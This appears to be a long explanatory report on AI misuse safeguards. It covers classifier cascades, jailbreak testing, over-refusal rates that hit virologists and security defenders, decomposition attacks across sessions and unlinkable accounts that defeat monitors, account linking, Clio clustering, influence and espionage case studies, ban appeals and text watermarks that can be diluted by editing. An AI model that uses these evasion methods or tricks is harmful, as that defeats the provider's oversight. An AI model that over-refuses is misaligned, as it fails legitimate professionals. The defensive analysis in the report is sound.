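In August the company rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts for comments, used the new version to produce training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly stay with Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags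 harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no catch rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reduced protection, or by how much.

OpenAI also uses a cascade, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A fast classifier checks whether each conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained as a judge, assigns the reply to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds detectors that monitor the model's activations. When a detector triggers, the service stops sending text to the user until another check clears it.

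OpenAI reported in its July system card for GPT-5.6 that the whole cascade caught 94.8% of the biology cases in its test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The test set was deliberately hard, with many borderline conversations, so the catch rate on more obvious abuse may be higher. OpenAI did not publish the corresponding false positive rate.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how often OpenAI's models refused harmful requests and how often they wrongly refused harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. A large gain in safety may well justify more wrong refusals, but they affect biologists with harmless questions.

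### Testing a defence

Providers mainly worry about universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on many forbidden requests with little adjustment. A jailbreak that works only once is less useful to someone who needs help with every step of a long project.

A sound test of a defence measures both how often an attack gets through and how useful the model remains when it does, because some attacks confuse the model so badly that its answers are of little use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, using the best universal jailbreak from its automated search. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced its ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes.

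That last figure covers only one known attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had seen the exact policy wording, the judge's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers, none of which an ordinary attacker gets. Four private firms with similar access to Astra's safeguards later found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

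Providers also rerun old attacks after every update, because a retrained classifier can lose an ability that its predecessor had.

### Why most alarms are false

If a service has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them involve serious misuse, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% will flag 95 of those 100. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it will also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations.

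In general, if b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

share of flags that are right = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Here b is 0.00001, and the answer is 0.9%. If reviewers spent three minutes on each flag, the day's queue would take about 500 hours, which is a day's work for about 70 people.

Suppose every flagged conversation goes through an independent second check with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

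| | Serious misuse | Innocent | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| After the detector | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

The queue shrinks to about nine hours of work, at the price of missing nine or ten more real cases.

The improvement depends heavily on the two checks being independent, meaning that an innocent conversation flagged by the detector is no more likely than any other innocent conversation to fail the second check. If the second check were run on all the day's traffic, it would wrongly flag 1%, or about 100,000 innocent conversations. If those included all 10,000 that the detector had flagged, the second check would clear none of them, and over 99% of the flags would still be wrong. Even if it cleared 70%, about 3,000 innocent conversations would remain, and only about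 3% of flags would be right. The overlap matters much less for real misuse. With these error rates, between 85 and 90 of the 100 cases are flagged by both checks, however their errors coincide.

In practice, checks are rarely independent, because developers often train them on the same examples and write them around the same policy. Some innocent conversations are also hard to classify. A toxicologist's question about nerve agents may get a high score from both a probe and a classifier for the same reason, and may alarm a human reviewer too. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce such shared errors.

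Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. But they measured this on attempted attacks, whereas the size of the review queue depends on how often both checks flag the same innocent conversations. A provider can measure that directly by running the second check on conversations that the detector flagged but people judged innocent, and counting how many it also flags.

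### The same words from a defender and an attacker

A request is dual-use if it could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Anthropic's examples from biology include live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Better training data cannot fully solve the problem of classifying dual-use requests, because a classifier that has only the text of a request must give the same score to a defender and an attacker who type the same sentence.

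Cybersecurity has many such cases. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. A security tester might use it to show a client what an intruder could take, and a thief could use it to get into people's accounts. OpenAI's general model refused to write the program, but the company's specialised security model, available only to approved users, complied.

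People disagree even about whether models should be allowed to find flaws in software, which is often the first step in fixing them. According to Anthropic's account, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, Fable 5 came under restrictions in June 2026 because Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that other available models could find the same vulnerability. It later relaxed this part of its policy and lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, but still blocks the other dual-use requests that Fable 5 blocked.

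Wrong refusals mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 turned out to reroute questions on biology, chemistry and security. Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

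An average refusal rate can hide how concentrated refusals are in a few professions. A service that refuses 0.05% of its 10 million daily conversations refuses 5,000 a day. If all of those came from 20,000 conversations with working virologists, a quarter of the virologists' conversations would end in refusal and no other users would be refused. Some virologists might switch to an open-weight model, where no provider could monitor their use. A provider should therefore measure refusal rates separately for the professions most likely to trigger refusals.

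### Verified access

The providers' main answer is to find out who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic relax some safeguards for users they have vetted.

| Programme | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Security professionals and organisations | General models without the usual cybersecurity blocks, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | The same, for advanced vulnerability research and authorised attack tests | Specialised security models that refuse less |
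| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Life-science organisations | Some higher-risk biology answers from the general models |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

OpenAI checks users' identities and requires them to attest legally to how they will use the models. Since September 1, 2026, individual Daybreak members have also had to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. Monitoring continues in these programmes, and the most dangerous requests are still prohibited. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for GPT-6 Cyber, a newer security model than GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model Daybreak Red began with.

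OpenAI's own tests show how much the standard safeguards restrict defenders. For ordinary users, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On a separate set of more aggressive requests, Astra completed only 3.5% even with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95% when OpenAI launched it in August.

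Biologists have waited longer for access to Anthropic's stronger Mythos models. In August the company still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, but it was working with the US government on a programme to open Mythos to life scientists and had just enrolled the first participants.

Vetting also changes the base-rate calculation. Misuse should be rarer among verified professionals, so an even smaller share of flags would be correct, and a higher threshold makes sense. For suspicious accounts, the threshold can be lower because misuse should be more common. If one in a hundred conversations from such accounts were serious misuse, about 91% of the flags from the detector in the earlier example would be correct. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can already apply a stricter refusal policy to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

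A user's verified identity is only indirect evidence of what they intend. An employee of a respected laboratory can misuse its access, and a thief can take over a verified account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its planning. A patient attacker can also divide a project into harmless-looking requests across many sessions, which no check on a single exchange will catch. The programmes also favour people with an employer who can vouch for them. Individuals can apply to Daybreak, but OpenAI's biology programme accepts organisations, so an independent biologist with a legitimate question may have to use models with the standard safeguards in place.

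## Finding coordinated abuse and deciding how to respond

Someone seeking a remote job under a false identity might ask a model for a cover letter in one conversation and for help with interview questions in another. Honest applicants make the same requests, so a classifier that checks one conversation at a time has no basis for flagging either. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses this example to argue that detecting such misuse requires state, meaning a memory that connects separate requests. The benchmark's attacker also has a weaker model on their own computer. If they use that model for the suspicious parts, the provider's log contains only the harmless ones.

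In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting a task helps an attacker. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. With all the parts in one message, the attacker obtained at least half of what was needed in 18.7% of runs. The rate rose to 26% when the parts came one by one in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Splitting made little difference with two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

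If the attacker also spreads the conversations over several accounts, even the complete history of each account may look harmless.

### Scoring a whole history

Some warning signs take few resources to track. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests the model has already refused, and for sudden shifts from asking ordinary questions to running code or accessing sensitive data.

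Combining the scores of many conversations is harder. Suppose three of a user's 200 conversations score 0.9 for harm and the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.063, close to an innocent user's. Taking the highest score would catch this user, but it fails when an attacker divides the task so finely that every part scores low.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist instead. Experts first list the components that a known type of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The user's record combines the sessions:

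V = v₁ OR v₂ OR ... OR vₙ

v₁ is the list of marks for the first session, and V, the user's combined record, has a 1 wherever any session had one. Suppose an attack needs four components. One session gives 1000, a request for a recipe gives 0000, and a session two weeks later gives 0010. The record is then 1010, which is two of the four components. The system flags the user when the record includes at least a chosen fraction of the components. Innocent sessions don't remove marks from the record, and repeated requests for the same component don't add any.

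Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 test cases.

| What the detector judges | Share of flags that are right | True positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages in the history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| The checklist (Magnet) | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from simply looking across sessions. The gap between the last two detectors is about five attacks if half the cases were attacks. Magnet's advantage was clearer when the attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. The 20-message detector's catch rate then fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

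The share of correct flags would be much lower on a real service. Given that half the test cases were harmful, Magnet's results imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. If one user in 10,000 were assembling an attack, the same rates would produce nearly 500 wrong flags for every right one. A provider could require more components before flagging anyone, but would then catch fewer attackers. Magnet also recognises only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and Isak and Dressman tested it on only two such attacks.

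Long agent sessions need a similar approach, because one session may contain hours of work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe that monitors the model's activations throughout a session. An automated red-teaming agent had found successful attacks for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. The probe failed to flag at least one successful attack for 16 behaviours. Language models used as classifiers did better than the probe on isolated requests when the false positive rate had to be low, so a provider may need both.

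### Linking accounts

A provider can only make use of a history of requests if it knows which requests belong together. Investigators usually begin with an account they already know to be abusive and look for others that share something unusual with it, such as a payment card, a device with the same rare combination of settings, or a distinctive prompt. Timing can also help link accounts, for example if twelve of them open within an hour, are active during the same shifts, and go inactive on the same holidays. Providers use these methods against spammers and scammers, and against networks of fake accounts that copy a model by distillation.

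A link between accounts is weaker evidence of coordination when many innocent people share it. A VPN hides a user's location by routing their traffic through another computer. If 20,000 customers use the same VPN address, treating it as a link would connect about 200 million pairs of users. A shared payment card is much stronger evidence, but it may belong to a family or an employer. Acting on several independent links is therefore safer than acting on one.

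Attackers can avoid many of these links. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers whose requests the provider cannot connect. They proved that, for a fixed attack without retries, the achievable balance between security and usefulness depends entirely on how innocent requests for the same capabilities are grouped. A useful defence is possible if ordinary users have lasting, recognisable identities, but if they also arrive under fresh identities, the monitor cannot distinguish them from attackers.

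The researchers then tested ten defences on 91 tasks. They required each defence to refuse at most 1% of innocent requests for the same capabilities and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On types of task the defences had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. Better scoring alone is unlikely to fix this. Making new accounts harder to obtain, for instance through identity or payment checks, might help more, but it would also exclude some legitimate users.

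### Clustering conversations with Clio

Providers can also search for patterns without starting from a suspect. In layered summarising, a model summarises each conversation, then summarises those summaries for an account or group of accounts. A reviewer reads the top layer and opens the lower ones only if something looks wrong. The weakness is that any detail left out of a conversation's summary is also missing from the layers above.

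Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by meaning. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means chooses a set number of centre points and assigns each description to the nearest. It moves each centre to the average position of its members, then repeats both steps until the groups settle.
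4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. The system arranges thousands of groups into broader categories, which analysts explore on a map or in a tree.

When analysts use Clio for general research, it discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any remaining summary that contains private information. The analysts see only the summaries.

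To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. This result supports using Clio to see what people generally use a model for, but the test does not measure how much abuse Clio finds. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, Clio produced no groups with private information. It is also cheap enough to run often. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a service with 10 million daily conversations would pay about $4,900 a day.

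The privacy result also does not apply to abuse investigations. In these, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This is hard to avoid, since a provider has to identify accounts to ban them, but users' privacy then depends on access controls instead of anonymity.

One Clio safety run found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation and removed them. Another run found accounts that used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play. The wording varied in several of the cases Clio found, so a simple search for matching text would have missed them.

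Clio also helps find errors in the classifiers that screen single exchanges. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the team found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged CV advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

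Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it cannot find a single extreme case. It is also weak at detecting a project that someone has split between different companies' models. Its summaries may carry some privacy risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how attackers might extract private information from systems like Clio. A minimum group size, for example, offers less protection if an attacker controls most of the conversations in the group.

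### The "Dark Clark" investigation

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian accounts wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its service. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they used VPNs to get around this restriction.

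According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models.

These reports led investigators to the Social Research Center, supposedly a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators discussed its wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing, so OpenAI inferred that they probably controlled the centre and were not just employees or observers (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). They ran it through an invented leader called Mia Clark, whose surname gave the operation its name, "Dark Clark". The centre's local staff apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. They wrote most of its articles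 themselves, so a search for AI-generated text would have revealed little about it.

The operators did use ChatGPT for some deception, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In May 2026 the group released a fake recording in which a Bolivian water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

Investigators could not rely on the operators' reports alone, since people exaggerate to their bosses. In one report, the operators claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament had responded to one. But it also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do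 with.

OpenAI could not establish who directed the operation. The operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence network, far more often than about any other Russian organisation, and they claimed credit for some of its known activities. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) cites outside investigators who had found Politology's invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in July. Nobody has shown that those subscriptions belonged to the Dark Clark accounts. A provider could check such invoices against its billing records, which outsiders cannot see.

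OpenAI banned the accounts, shared information with the authorities and published its findings. It rated the campaign 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. No operation it had previously reported disrupting had reached that level.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles and rated this part of the campaign 4. It thought a commercial firm might be running the campaign for a client but could not identify the firm.

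### Other routes to an operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company's August investigation began with social media posts, which led to the International Burke Institute, a body that presented itself as an expert community in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian operators were connected to several people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. The institute denies that it is a fake think tank, but *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a professor it listed as an expert said she had no connection with it.

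OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) gives more detail on linking accounts. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts that generated posts criticising American technology policy. On X, it found other accounts spreading false claims of a ChatGPT data breach, although its models had not written those posts. These accounts reposted text from the first group, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it were new, had few or no followers, and looked fake. OpenAI judged that the two groups were probably one network. It also found images in common with an older Chinese operation, but did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

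The model did much more of the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, carrying out 80 to 90% of it by the company's estimate. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers divided the campaign into small technical tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its defences. The log of this campaign recorded much of the attack itself, whereas Dark Clark's log mostly contained office reports about activities elsewhere.

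### Choosing a response

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | The breach is minor or the user may not know the rule | An abuser learns what the provider noticed |
| Limit the account | Suspicion is serious but uncertain | Abuse can continue more slowly, and an innocent user gets a worse service |
| Ban the account | The evidence is strong or the harm is continuing | The abuser may return, and the provider loses sight of them |
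| Keep watching | The provider has found only part of a network | People may suffer harm that the provider could have prevented |
| Share indicators with other firms | The operation uses several services | A mistake can follow an innocent person from one company to another |
| Report to the authorities | Someone may be in danger, or the crime is serious | Police receive private conversations and may act on a false alarm |

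These responses can be combined. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the espionage campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Waiting can reveal more accounts, but while it makes sense for a spam network whose posts nobody reads, it is hard to justify when an attacker is copying a victim's files.

Indicators include account names, internet addresses and websites that help another company recognise the same operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and exposed a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI banned the accounts, sent further indicators to other companies and the authorities, and made it harder for the scammers to return. OpenAI could see the scammers drafting and translating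 messages that WhatsApp, because of encryption, normally cannot read unless someone reports them.

Deciding whether to report a user to the police is hardest when the user seems dangerous but has not clearly threatened anyone. OpenAI faced this decision before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

### Wrong bans and appeals

Much of the activity in threat investigations is ambiguous. In October 2025, OpenAI described a "gray zone" of activities that could be innocent or part of an operation, including translating text, modifying code and building a website. Coordinated behaviour can also be innocent, such as when students in a class paste the same prompt from their teacher, on the same network and at the same time.

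A person who is wrongly banned can lose their work, their saved conversations and a tool they need for their job. Wrongly banning a deployer may do much more damage. If the provider cancels the writing app's API key because of one fraudster, every user of the app loses the service. When the deployer can identify its users, the provider should normally ask it to remove the fraudster first, unless the deployer seems to be involved.

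Anthropic does not take automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. Authorised staff review the conversations first, since a group may include people who have done nothing wrong. The company generally avoids removing accounts for a single breach of its ban on sexual content, but it removed the role-play network because the accounts were working together.

OpenAI and Anthropic allow users to appeal bans. A useful appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision, and a reason specific enough for the user to answer. For example, a student wrongly banned because classmates used the same prompt could explain this if told "Your account appears to belong to a network sending spam", but would not know what to explain if told only "You violated our policies". Providers have a good reason not to reveal every signal, because abusers would learn which ones to avoid, but naming the suspected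 conduct reveals much less. The provider should also keep the relevant logs until the appeal ends.

Successful appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, receives 200 appeals, and restores 50 accounts. If those reversals were correct, at least 0.5% of the bans were wrong, but some innocent users will have given up or opened a new account instead of appealing. A provider would learn more by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of all bans, whether or not they were appealed.

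### Whether disruption works

Published cases show that providers can find some sophisticated operations, but not what proportion they find, and the companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers seven named operations, four of them covert influence campaigns, but that share doesn't measure how much of all misuse is political propaganda. A company may also have an interest in the subject of a case. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI, which wants to build data centres in America, was not a neutral party when it exposed Chinese posts against them.

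Some banned users return. In 2024, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation called "Stop News". OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operation was using ChatGPT again, for posts and for websites posing as the same news outlets as before, and was using other companies' tools to make videos. Even so, exposure may have had some effect. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. This is better evidence than a count of bans, because an outsider observed a change in the campaign itself. But it doesn't show that the campaign became less persuasive, or that the ban caused the change.

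A provider also has little power over the rest of an operation. The Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI's ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Operators can switch to open-weight models, too. OpenAI reported in February that one Chinese influence programme emphasised running Chinese open-weight models on its own machines.

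A campaign's small audience is weak evidence that efforts to disrupt it worked. OpenAI gave June's two Chinese campaigns low ratings of 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale, but they might have failed without any ban. The more successful campaigns had time to spread. OpenAI dates the Iranian articles from July 2025 to October 2026, so they were still appearing in the month it published its report. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that one fake author's posts remained on the American site Daily Kos.

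Ratings on the Breakout Scale depend on what investigators can find. OpenAI originally gave Stop News a rating of 3, partly because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add material without permission, and OpenAI lowered the rating to 2. Even a correct rating measures only how far a campaign spread, not how many people it persuaded. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

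Journalists, government agencies and researchers who follow individual operations currently do most of the outside measurement. They could learn much more if providers told them when each operation was banned and which public accounts were linked to it. Researchers could then compare the operation's posts and audience before and after the ban. Operations that providers discovered at about the same time but banned later for other reasons could serve as the comparison group.

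The harm from scams should be easier to measure because victims lose money, but OpenAI does not know the total losses from the Cambodian network. The scammers' own messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify these figures. Banks and police could compare reported losses before and after a ban if someone connected the victims' payments to the network.

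## Watermarking generated text

Banning an account does not help people who have already received its emails, but a text watermark could help an investigator recognise that a particular provider's model wrote them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed an early method in 2022 while working at OpenAI. He argued in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that most harmful uses of a text model depend on hiding the model's involvement. This is true of phishing and mass-produced propaganda, but not of an agent that breaks into a network.

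### Replacing chance with a key

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more, and software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, gives the example "The weather today is cold and". The next word might be "grey" with a probability of 50%, "overcast" with 30%, "gloomy" with 15% or "cloudy" with 5%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 gives "grey", a number between 0.5 and 0.8 gives "overcast", and so on. The software adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process.

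The simplest watermark would replace the random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few tokens, using a hash function like those that expose tampering in logs. Anyone with the key and the text can recompute the number, which looks random to everyone else. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew pi could recognise the game from a record of the moves.

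Checking this simple version requires the original prompt. Suppose the key gives 0.62 and the text contains "overcast". To confirm that these match, the checker has to run the model again on the prompt and find that "overcast" covered the range from 0.5 to 0.8. An investigator with a suspicious email rarely has the prompt. Practical schemes therefore use the key to give every candidate token its own value, so that the watermark can be detected with only the text and the key.

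### Aaronson's proposal

In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key, the preceding tokens and each candidate for the next token together determine a number, r, between 0 and 1. The software picks the candidate with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability. When all candidates are equally likely, this is the one with the highest r.

| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
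| grey | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The software picks "overcast" here. "Cloudy" has the highest r, but its probability is too low for it to be chosen. Over many different contexts, each candidate is picked in proportion to its probability. (−ln(r)/p behaves like a random waiting time with rate p, and the chance that a given wait ends first is its share of the total rate.) Someone without the key therefore sees the same mix of words as in unwatermarked text.

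The detector computes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). Without a watermark, the sum averages 1 per token. In watermarked text, it averages 1.5 per token where the model had two equally likely candidates and 1 where it had only one.

OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a watermarking prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. OpenAI never released it. According to Aaronson in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea of watermarking and leave for a competitor.

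Aaronson also considered storing every output and searching the store, and thought this might be necessary in serious cases involving the police. But telling people whether a text is in the store could reveal how others use the model. Searches would also return meaningless matches for text that any model would write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

Under this scheme, the key and the preceding tokens fix every r, so people who make the same request tend to get the same reply. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe this side effect as a loss of variety across replies that doesn't change the quality of any single reply. Providers can reduce this loss by varying the seed, the value that starts the random number generator.

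### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, took a different approach and changed the probabilities themselves. For each new token, the software follows four steps:

1. It hashes the previous token, together with a secret key if the provider wants to keep the watermark private, and uses the result as a seed.
2. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, for example two equal halves.
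3. It adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token in the usual way.

A boost of 2, a typical value in their experiments, multiplies each green token's weight by about 7.4 relative to the red ones. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. A red word that starts at 99.9% stays at 99.3% or higher, so the boost rarely forces a bad choice where only one word fits. A stricter version bans red tokens, which could prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

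The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, text from someone who doesn't know the lists should be about half green. For G green tokens out of T, the test is:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count of green tokens is above the expected number. Suppose the fraudster's bank email has 200 tokens, of which about 100 should be green by chance. If the detector finds 130, z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 100,000 times.

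If the fraudster replaces 40% of the tokens at random, the 120 remaining tokens are still 65% green, so they contribute 78 green tokens on average. Half of the 80 new tokens are green by chance, which adds 40. The expected green count falls to 118 and z to 2.55, a score that about 1 in 200 unmarked texts would reach. A provider that checked a million human texts at that threshold would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them.

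The real loss would be larger, because each replacement also changes the seed for the next token. An original token is certain to keep its colour only if the token before it also survives. If the replacements are scattered at random, both tokens survive at only 36% of the 200 positions, or 72. The expected count is then about 111 and z is about 1.5. Of unmarked texts, 1 in 16 would score at least that high.

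Basing the seed on more of the preceding tokens makes the lists harder for an outsider to work out, but each edit then disrupts the watermark in more of the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend using two or three tokens for the basic method.

In the paper's experiments with a small open model and passages of about 200 tokens, an average of 159.5 tokens per passage were green. A threshold of z = 4 caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages, but only 76.7% when the boost was halved. The missed passages were mostly ones that the model had memorised or that followed a fixed format, such as lists of dates and times.

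The test flagged none of the roughly 500 human passages, but that is too few passages to confirm the calculated false positive rate of about 1 in 30,000. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) points out that the calculation assumes the lists for different preceding tokens are independent. Repetition can also inflate the count of green tokens. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human biography that repeats the name 40 times gains 40 green tokens. The detector should therefore count each pair of tokens only once.

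### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software hashes a key with the last four tokens to get a seed, then uses the seed to give each candidate token a score of 0 or 1 for each round.

Raschka works through a three-round tournament. "Grey" scores 1, 0 and 1 in the three rounds, "overcast" 0, 1 and 0, "gloomy" 0, 0 and 1, and "cloudy" 1, 0 and 0. The software first draws eight entrants according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. Here it draws "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each.

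| Round | Match | Scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | cloudy v grey | 1–1 | cloudy, at random |
| First | overcast v grey | 0–1 | grey |
| First | gloomy v overcast | 0–0 | overcast, at random |
| First | grey v grey | 1–1 | grey |
| Second | cloudy v grey | 0–0 | grey, at random |
| Second | overcast v grey | 1–0 | overcast |
| Final | grey v overcast | 1–0 | grey |

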